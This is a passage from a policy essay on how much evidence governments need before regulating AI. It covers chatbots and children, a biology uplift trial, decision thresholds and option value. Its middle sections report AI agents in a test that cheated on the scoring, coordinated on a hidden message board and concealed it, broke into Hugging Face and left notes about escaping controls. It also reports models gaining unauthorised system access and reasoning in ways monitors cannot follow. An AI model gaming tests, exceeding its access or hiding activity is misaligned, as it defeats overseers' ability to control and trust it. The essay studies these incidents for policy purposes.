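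Ambrose would instead have Congress require devices to offer an optional "child flag." A parent would set it once, and apps and websites would have to check for it and block children from age-restricted content. This would avoid making every adult prove their age to a chatbot company. The report also recommends parental controls, measures for conversations about suicide, and more funding for research. But a flag protects only children whose parents set it, and the parents of a child in trouble may not know that the child uses a chatbot. Australia's experience with social media suggests that bans do not solve this problem either.

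Ambrose also tells lawmakers not to promote an "addiction" narrative. The research partly supports this, because the questionnaires lack clinical validation and distress may cause heavy use instead of resulting from it. There is less support for Ambrose's advice not to make a scapegoat of sycophancy. Diel and colleagues found no studies of its effect on patients, but tests show that chatbots reinforce delusions, and a company can reduce this tendency without checking anyone's age or denying children access. None of the studies described here tested a child flag or parental controls, so the evidence for Ambrose's preferred measures is no stronger than the evidence for the ones the report rejects.

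In Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), law professor Gaia Bernstein argues that companion chatbots threaten public health, especially children's, and that lawmakers should frame their solutions around that threat. Unlike a ban, a recall removes a particular product after signs of danger and leaves safer ones on the market. Recalls would suit chatbots that run on a company's servers, but not open-weight models.

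Recalls would also make better use of individual cases than a ban on all chatbots for minors would. A record of a chatbot encouraging self-harm is strong evidence of a defect in that product, though it reveals little about chatbots in general. A regulator could order the company to correct the defect and then test the new version with the same kind of conversation, much as Bastani and colleagues tested GPT Tutor against GPT Base. The regulator would need access to the company's records, which SB 243's annual count of referrals does not provide.

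## Severe harms that cannot be studied by waiting for cases

A regulator can wait for a few well-documented cases before recalling a faulty chatbot, because each case harms a small number of people and the company can correct the product. That approach fails if someone uses a language model to help start a pandemic, or if AI agents permanently escape human control. The first case could do damage that no later rule could repair, so governments have to judge these dangers before any case occurs.

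### What a record without catastrophes excludes

People often take the absence of an AI catastrophe so far as a sign of safety. Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability, p, in every year, and that one year has no influence on the next. The chance of n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, a record excludes any value of p that would have made such a quiet record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest annual probability that the record does not exclude:

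p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual probability not excluded |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

ChatGPT has been public for about four years, so its record rules out very few levels of annual risk. The 53% is not an estimate of the danger, however, because we would also expect four years without a severe harm if the annual risk were one in a million.

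Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is about three in a billion per conversation, which still allows about three catastrophes in the next billion. With either unit, a period without a catastrophe cannot rule out a 95% chance of at least one in the next period of the same length.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely when developers replace their models every few months. Suppose the risk is 0.1% in the first year and triples each year as models improve. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is then almost 99%, but the risk in the fifth year is 8.1%. Better safeguards could also make the risk fall. In either case, if earlier models weren't capable of causing a catastrophe, the fact that none occurred is poor evidence about the risk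 from a more capable model.

Plentiful data on small failures may not help much either. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke) analysed 25,400 sessions in which AI agents wrote software at the evaluator Apollo Research. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes. If a developer halved the cost of mistakes in the other sessions but it tripled in the costliest 1%, the total would stay the same, although most users would see an improvement.

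The two statistical curves that best fit the Apollo data give very different predictions. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 under one curve and about $760,000 under the other. Predictions about software mistakes differ this much even with 25,400 observations, so extrapolating from minor incidents to a pandemic would be far less reliable.

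### Studying the parts of a biological catastrophe

Researchers can still study some of the steps that would have to come before a catastrophe. For a language model to contribute to a biological attack, somebody must want to carry one out, the model must give correct help, and the person must be able to use that help in a laboratory. Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
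|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Whether the model answers difficult questions correctly | Whether a novice could use the answers |
| Trials with novices | Whether people with a model get further in harmless laboratory work | Skilled attackers, and obstacles outside the laboratory |
| Near misses | Whether people try, and whether safeguards stop them | Attempts that nobody noticed |
| Expert forecasts | A judgment on every step, including those nobody can test | A check against what actually happens |

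Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was one of these models. Evaluations were the main evidence for these decisions. The companies had not shown that a novice could succeed with a model's help, but leading models by then outperformed experts on some biology tests, so developers could no longer argue that their models knew too little to be dangerous.

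Most evidence about attempts comes from the companies. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a report covering December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful. This could have been a near miss, but somebody planning an attack seems unlikely to apply for scientific funding, and scientists sometimes propose such research for legitimate reasons. Anthropic also selected its most notable cases, so they don't show how often people try.

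### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on whether novices can use a model's help comes from a randomised trial in Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that used harmless materials and together resembled making a virus. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 participants had only the internet.

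Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. People with the models did somewhat better in four of the five individual tasks and got further in nearly all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that a model made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

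Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Like the people in the Oxford trial of health advice, these novices got much less out of the models than one would expect from the models' test scores. They may not have known what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, and some of the work may be easier to learn by watching.

The trial was too small to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. It would also need newer models, since those in the trial date from mid-2025. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real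 attempt harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The trial also provided a rare check on expert forecasts. Specialists and forecasters with strong records had predicted that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet and 27% with the models. Most participants failed, and the second figure was far too high. But the predictions implied that the models would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial's results do not rule out that ratio. The forecasters may have underestimated how hard the work was while being roughly right about how much a model helps.

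Companies have also run their own trials. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as seeing "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model adds to people's abilities. The remark includes no figures, so readers cannot tell from it whether newer models help more than those in Hong and colleagues' trial did.

### What "cannot rule out" should trigger

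Even after the Massachusetts trial, a developer could truthfully write that it cannot rule out a doubling of novices' success. The same will be true of most capable models after any trial of practical size. A government that forbade release for this reason would forbid nearly every release. But if it acted only when a test found clear evidence of danger, developers could postpone safeguards by running weak tests, which rarely find such evidence.

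The phrase "cannot rule out" is more useful if the developer also has to state how much help it cannot rule out and how thoroughly it tested. "We cannot rule out that novices succeed 2.6 times as often, after an eight-week trial" is much more reassuring than "we cannot rule out any amount of help, after a set of written questions". An if-then commitment could specify the largest effect that a developer may fail to rule out before safeguards begin. The developer would then have a reason to pay for better tests, much as European chemical companies must supply data if they want to sell their products.

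The response should also depend on whether people can undo it. A filter on dangerous biology questions is reasonable given this kind of doubt, because the company can loosen it if a larger trial finds little danger. Delaying the release of a model's weights is also reasonable, because nobody can reverse the release. Stopping the development of all such models would need much stronger evidence, because the doubt concerns one kind of help that safeguards may be able to block.

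Filters still have drawbacks. Amodei lists strong biological safeguards among the measures that were commercially costly to Anthropic, and legitimate researchers may lose help they need. Announced safeguards may also fail to work. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest assessment, Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. If "cannot rule out" triggers a safeguard, it should also trigger regular tests of that safeguard by somebody outside the company.

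### OpenAI's agents and the government response

The evidence on loss of control changed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking ability (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). About 1,200 of them used a hidden message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

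The agents' main aim was apparently to cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026) summarises METR and Redwood Research's findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the results. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of that larger effort.

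The public learned of the incident because OpenAI reported it, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Other incidents emerged when companies searched their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. It missed the fourth, which happened in January, and found it only in August while gathering records for METR.

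Anthropic then ran a much broader search, covering 481 million records, and found no other case as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that the first stage picked out, so the result depends partly on how accurately it assesses behaviour like its own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

Governments at first responded to the Hugging Face break-in mainly by seeking information. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all its records of the incident, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In September, senators from both parties sent the company questions (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley,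 asked 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

At the hearing Hawley chaired on 30 September, senators disagreed about slowing AI development. Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet heavily, would let AI agents operate without controls. The law professor Paul Ohm proposed making companies liable when their agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, even if the companies were not at fault. Such a rule would give companies a reason to be careful, but it would require nothing of them after a near miss that caused none of these harms.

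*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, calls for a government inquiry into systemic failures that could lead to regulation. An inquiry with the power to demand documents could examine what OpenAI kept outside METR and Redwood's investigation. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) similarly stresses that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do.

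In February 2026, five months before the break-in, Bengio and colleagues judged in the International AI Safety Report that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The break-in is consistent with their assessment, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents.

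The July attack did make the judgment less reassuring. In February, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. In July, hundreds of them worked together for days and tried to conceal it. The two observations aren't directly comparable, because the first concerns what a single agent does reliably and the second what a large group managed once. But an official who relied on the half-hour figure would probably not have expected the July attack. Bengio and colleagues had also warned that tests before release might fail to detect dangerous capabilities, and at OpenAI the test itself created the danger.

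### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies also try to show by argument that the danger is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they act against people's intentions. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been detected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser forms. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, and acknowledged that its models might be better at hiding capabilities or recognising tests than it believed.

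Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples omitted from the public version, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

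Governments should not treat this agreement as lasting reassurance. If the risk is low because models cannot yet do enough damage, that conclusion may not hold for the next model. A conclusion based on safeguards that also work on more capable models would last longer, but Jurkovic and colleagues found those safeguards less convincing.

METR's only source for the review was Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could not check the report's claims against the company's records. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

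METR had much better access when it assessed a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research until people can no longer manage the consequences. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger.

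A policy needs to specify whether it requires an expert's best guess about safety or a demonstration of it. On METR's reading, Anthropic could have met a rule that required the risk to be probably low, but not one that required a developer to rule out catastrophic misalignment with confidence.

### Whether near misses are evidence of catastrophe

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that the recent incidents were "our warning shots". If agents can escape a test, work together and conceal what they are doing, several steps towards a catastrophe are no longer hypothetical. Later agents are also likely to be more capable than the ones that took those steps.

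Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, are more hopeful because the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm. This fits their view that AI develops gradually enough for people to notice problems and respond. They think existing methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in, and they want companies to invest in such methods and to be liable for what their agents do. But they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing.

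Near misses can show which precautions work. A security executive told the Senate hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system guided the attacker and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Other utilities can do the same at almost no cost, whatever they believe about the chance of catastrophe.

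It is harder to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe from near misses. Suppose a catastrophe requires that agents escape, that the company fails to notice in time, and that the agents can do irreversible damage. An official who had put each of the first two at 10% might raise both to 50% after July. If the steps are independent, the combined probability of the first two rises from 1% to 25%, and the estimated risk of catastrophe becomes 25 times as high. But the break-in provides little evidence about the chance of irreversible damage. The overall risk is 2.5% if that chance is one in ten, but still tiny if it is one in a million. The incidents are therefore good evidence that the danger is greater than many people had assumed, but they don't help much in estimating its size.

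The argument that problems surface early also has a weakness, because people can only count the incidents they find. Agents that hid their tracks well would not be on the list, so we cannot conclude from the known cases that all such agents are clumsy. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. Fewer incidents would then at least go unnoticed through carelessness, as Anthropic's January case did for seven months.

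Investigators may also lose access to agents' reasoning, one of their best sources, which METR and Redwood could examine along with the agents' actions. Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in a way that was not entirely in English and not fully understandable to people. He knew of no reliable way to monitor such a model. If such reasoning becomes common, a fall in reported incidents could mean either that agents are behaving better or that nobody can tell what they are doing.

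## Whether acting too early or too late costs more

How much evidence a government should require depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. Philosophers of science debated this idea long before language models existed.

### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid weighing this risk. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough, and that judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking a drug for a lethal amount of poison should want to be much surer than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic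 bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. That evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. Whether the laboratory accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe, its verdict will suit only one of them. If it reports the probability that the batch is safe, each can decide whether to use it.

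A health ministry could use the same division of labour. Researchers would estimate the probability that the symptom chatbot keeps people from urgent care, and the ministry would decide whether that was high enough to justify an emergency number or a refusal rule. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which is also uncertain. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he conceded that this was one of the strongest objections to his view.

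A more practical objection is that researchers make consequential choices before they have any probability to report. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives the example of dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of cancer in rats that became central to regulation. Pathologists re-examined the same rat liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and got different results each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they settled it by vote.

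A pathologist who classifies every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxins look safer, which could lead to weak regulation and more disease. Classifying them all as cancer makes dioxins look more dangerous, which could impose needless costs on industry. Douglas concludes that scientists should consider these consequences when they make such choices, but not that they may see whatever they want to see. She supports hiding which animals received the chemical where possible.

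Researchers who study language models make similar choices. For example, Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted same-day advice in an emergency as an error. An official who received only the error rate could not undo that choice. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works best if researchers also report how their estimate would change under other reasonable choices. Even then, scientists who advise governments must make some value judgments for practical reasons, according to Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*.

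### The probability at which a rule is worth its cost

Suppose a rule costs C a year whether or not the suspected harm is real, and averts harm worth B a year if it is. If the probability that the harm is real is p, the rule's expected gain is pB − C. This is positive when

p > C / B

B is the harm that the rule would avert, which may be much less than the total harm. If the rule costs 10 a year and would avert 50, the government should act when the probability that the harm is real is above 20%. Comparing the two possible errors gives the same threshold. Acting on a false alarm wastes 10 a year, while failing to act on a real harm loses 40, which is the 50 in harm minus the 10 saved by not having the rule. The threshold is therefore 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%.

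Each measure has its own threshold. If displaying an emergency number has drawbacks equal to 1 unit of harm and would prevent 20 units if language models cause the harm, it is justified when the probability that they do is above 5%. If a refusal rule has drawbacks of 40 units and would prevent 50, the probability must be above 80%. A ministry that puts the probability at 30% should require the number but not the refusal. Hill, writing about drugs and cigarettes, reached much the same conclusion without a formula, that some measures need stronger evidence than others.

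A government that always acted at exactly 20% would raise a false alarm four times out of five and still break even. A count of past false alarms therefore cannot show that governments act too early unless it also includes how much damage the errors did. Resilience changes the threshold too. If hospitals improved their security so that cyberattacks did half as much damage, a rule that had averted 50 would avert only 25, and its threshold would rise to 40%.

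Jeffrey recognised that Pascal's wager follows the same pattern of reasoning as the formula. When the stakes are extreme, both can justify acting on a very small probability. If the harm averted is a thousand times the cost of acting, for example, any probability above 0.1% is enough. People who use the formula for catastrophes therefore need some reason to believe that the probability is more than a guess.

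### One rule over ten years

The simple threshold leaves out the possibility of learning more. Suppose the government is planning for ten years, and a study will establish after two years whether the harm is real. As before, there is a 30% probability that the harm is real, and the rule costs 10 a year and prevents 50 a year in harm if it is. The unit could be millions of dollars, and the calculation ignores interest.

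| Policy | First two years | Next eight years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Wait for the study | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| Adopt a rule now and repeal it if the study finds no harm | 10 | 96 | 106 |

The permanent rule averts an expected 15 a year (30% of 50) and costs 10, so it gains 5 a year, or 50 over ten years. If the government waits, it gains nothing for two years. There is then a 30% chance that the study finds harm, in which case the rule gains 40 a year for eight years, or 320, so the expected gain from waiting is 96. The repealable rule gains 5 a year while the study runs and then has the same prospects as waiting.

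The 30% probability is above the 20% threshold, yet waiting is worth almost twice as much as the permanent rule, because there is a 70% chance that the rule will go on costing 10 a year for eight years after everyone knows it is useless.

The advantage of waiting depends on how long the study takes. Each extra year reduces the value of waiting by 12, so a six-year study would reduce it to 48, slightly less than the value of the permanent rule. Such a delay is quite possible, since getting from a grant application to a law may take four to eight years.

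The study also has to be good enough to change the decision. Waiting is worth about 74 if the study has an 80% chance of detecting a real harm and a 5% chance of reporting a harm that isn't real. But suppose its chance of detecting a real harm is only 36%, the same as the Massachusetts trial's chance of detecting a doubling in novices' odds of success. If that study found no harm, the probability of harm would fall from 30% to about 22%, still above the 20% threshold. The government should adopt the rule whatever such a study finds, so it gains nothing by waiting.

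### Option value and two kinds of irreversibility

Economists use the term option value, or more precisely quasi-option value, for the value of being able to learn before making a commitment. The idea dates to 1974 papers by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and by Claude Henry. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. The value of the crops is known, but the forest might contain valuable genetic information or very little. The government can never get the forest back once it is cleared, but if it waits, it can keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if not.

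The OECD defines option value as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment. In the ten-year example, the government could commit to a permanent rule, worth 50, or to never having one, worth 0. Waiting is worth 96, so the option value is 46.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose irreversible options too often, even if they are not risk-averse. However, the OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth, such as how to count their benefits to the rest of the world.

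Option value can be a reason either to regulate language models now or to wait. Adopting a rule that is hard to repeal removes the option of leaving the technology alone, while waiting removes the option of preventing harm that is hard to undo. The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy, where a government that acts early can lose money it cannot recover, and one that acts late can allow warming it cannot reverse.

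Suppose harm done in the first two years makes later action useless, perhaps because a dangerous open-weight model has already spread. Waiting is then worth 0 instead of 96, while the permanent rule is still worth 50 and the repealable rule 106. The same calculation gives the probability of harm above which adopting the rule now is better than waiting:

| | Later action would still work | Delay makes later action useless |
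|---|---|---|
| The rule is permanent | 56% | 20% |
| The government can repeal the rule | 20% | 5% |

The cost of the rule and the size of the harm are the same in all four cases. Two people could therefore agree on both and set evidence thresholds more than ten times apart, if one is thinking of a permanent rule and the other of a model that nobody can recall.

If later action would still work, adopting the repealable rule now beats waiting only if the chance that the government would repeal it after a reassuring study is above about 82%. Rules tend to become entrenched, so expecting a chance that high may be optimistic. An expiry date is safer. If the rule lapses after two years, the government has the study and no rule, as it would if it had waited, but it has also had two years of protection with an expected value of 10. Waiting would still be better if companies had to spend more than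 about 14 on equipment before the rule began and could not recover the money.

### Learning with time and learning through use

In the ten-year example, the study takes two years whatever the government does. Two economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions largely because they differ on whether government action affects how long it takes to gather evidence.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but the longer none occurs, the less likely it seems. In the main example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By the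 model's formula, the probability falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and 8% after twenty.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage. With the old technology, output grows by 2% a year. If it grows by 2.6% with the new one, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also means that more of the technology's value lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. Where the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster growth favours quicker adoption.

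Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harm is more likely to be discovered as more people use the technology. This assumption is the main reason the two models can lead to different optimal speeds of adoption.

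Releasing a chatbot can be better than blocking it, even if it is expected to do more harm than good in the first year, when only a year of use can reveal whether it is harmful. Suppose a chatbot brings benefits worth 10 a year and has a 30% chance of doing harm worth 40 a year. The expected harm is 12 a year, so releasing it leads to an expected loss of 2 in the first year. If it proves harmful, the regulator withdraws it. There is a 70% chance that it proves harmless and brings benefits of 10 in the second year, which adds an expected 7. The expected gain over the two years is therefore 5, whereas a regulator who keeps the chatbot off the market gains nothing and learns nothing about whether it is harmful.

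If a laboratory could find the answer in the same year without any public use, the regulator should wait. That would avoid the first-year loss and still bring the expected 7 in the second. And if nobody could withdraw the chatbot after release, releasing it would lose an expected 2 in both years. Gans summarises how the chance to learn changes the best rate of adoption in the first period, compared with having no chance to learn:

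| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| Learning with time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm before learning anything more, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

Both kinds of learning happen with language models. Evaluations and trials with novices are laboratory learning, but Gans points out that laboratory learning is harder when AI interacts with human behaviour, as it does with schoolwork, loneliness and health advice. People may have to use a chatbot for months before anyone can tell how it affects them.

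But using a product reveals its effects only if somebody measures them. In Gans' model, full adoption in the first period always reveals any harm, yet nearly full adoption of social media among teenagers did not settle the dispute over its harms. Researchers would probably learn most when some people use a chatbot and similar people do not, as in the experiment in Turkish schools. Gans' argument therefore supports a staged release with a comparison group more strongly than a release to everyone at once.

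Learning about an irreversible catastrophe from widespread use could mean waiting until it happens. Even laboratory tests of AI agents are not always safe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both learning with time and learning through use. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a technology can scale up in a given period, gives the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator does not know how companies learn. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This makes gradual release attractive even to people who disagree about the two earlier models. But for language models, a regulator would still have to decide whether to cap users, computing power or abilities, and capping one may do little to limit the others.

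### The numbers nobody has

Governments do not know most of the numbers these calculations require, including the probability of harm. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses. They call the uncertainty about their model's inputs "huge", and their 40 and 60 years are best understood as illustrations.

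Governments also do not know how much harm a rule would avert or what benefits people would lose. Most of the inputs in the expected-harm preprint on cyberattacks were assumptions. If the rule in the example might avert from 12 to 200 a year, its threshold could be anywhere from 83% down to 5%.

When a government has no probability to work with, it could use maximin, as Gardiner did in his version of the precautionary principle. It would then adopt any restriction that does less damage than the harm it might prevent, however unlikely that harm is. Jeffrey thought this was too cautious as a general policy but sometimes right, and that nobody had explained when. Gardiner's four conditions, published fifty years later, can be read as an attempt to explain this.

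Governments know much more about whether anyone could withdraw a model or repeal a rule. In the ten-year example, these facts alone moved the threshold from 5% to 56%, so officials can make considerable progress without agreeing on a probability. Some cases are still unclear. A company can switch off a homework chatbot in a day, but a school may need years to change back if its teachers have rearranged their courses around it.

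### Competition between companies and countries

Companies may release models too early even if they have no rivals. In the two-year chatbot example, the expected benefits to society in the first year are 10 and the expected harm is 12. If the company receives all the benefits but pays for only a quarter of the harm, it expects a gain of 7 and will release the chatbot, despite the expected loss of 2 to society. Companies may also choose the wrong uses for their models. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

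They show that a tax equal to the expected damage a company does not bear would correct this, if the government could set it separately for each sector. Governments seldom have the information to do that. A cruder policy can still improve on doing nothing. The government would let sectors with low potential damage adopt the technology freely, and keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

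A further reason to hurry is that a company that delays a chatbot for two years to study it may lose its customers to a competitor. But most of that loss is the competitor's gain, so society loses much less than the company does, and a government should not count the whole loss as a cost of regulation. If a rule applies to every company, much of the loss disappears.

Foreign competition changes the result. If half of the harm continues because users switch to foreign models that the rule does not cover, the rule averts 25 a year instead of 50, and its threshold rises from 20% to 40%. At a probability of 30%, a permanent rule would then lose 25 over ten years. Waiting would be worth 36 and a repealable rule 31, so waiting would become the best choice. If the rule also cost the country 5 a year in lost business, the threshold would rise to 60%. The argument that China would not pause if the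 United States did is therefore relevant, but its strength depends on how much harm a national rule would still prevent. Foreign competition weakens rules on who may use a model in hospitals or schools much less than it weakens limits on developing one.

Global harms create the opposite problem, because a country that acts also protects others. Suppose five equally affected countries could each adopt a rule that costs 10 a year and averts 50 in harm worldwide. Each would receive only 10 of the benefit from its own rule, so none would gain by acting alone even if the harm were certain. If all five agreed to act, each would pay 10 and avoid 50, and the threshold for acting would return to a 20% probability of harm.

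Each government also has a reason to let another go first. A country that tries a rule and measures the results bears the burden of doing so, while every other country can use the findings. If they all do this, the study they are waiting for may never happen. Governments could avoid this by agreeing to try different rules at the same time and to measure the effects in the same way.
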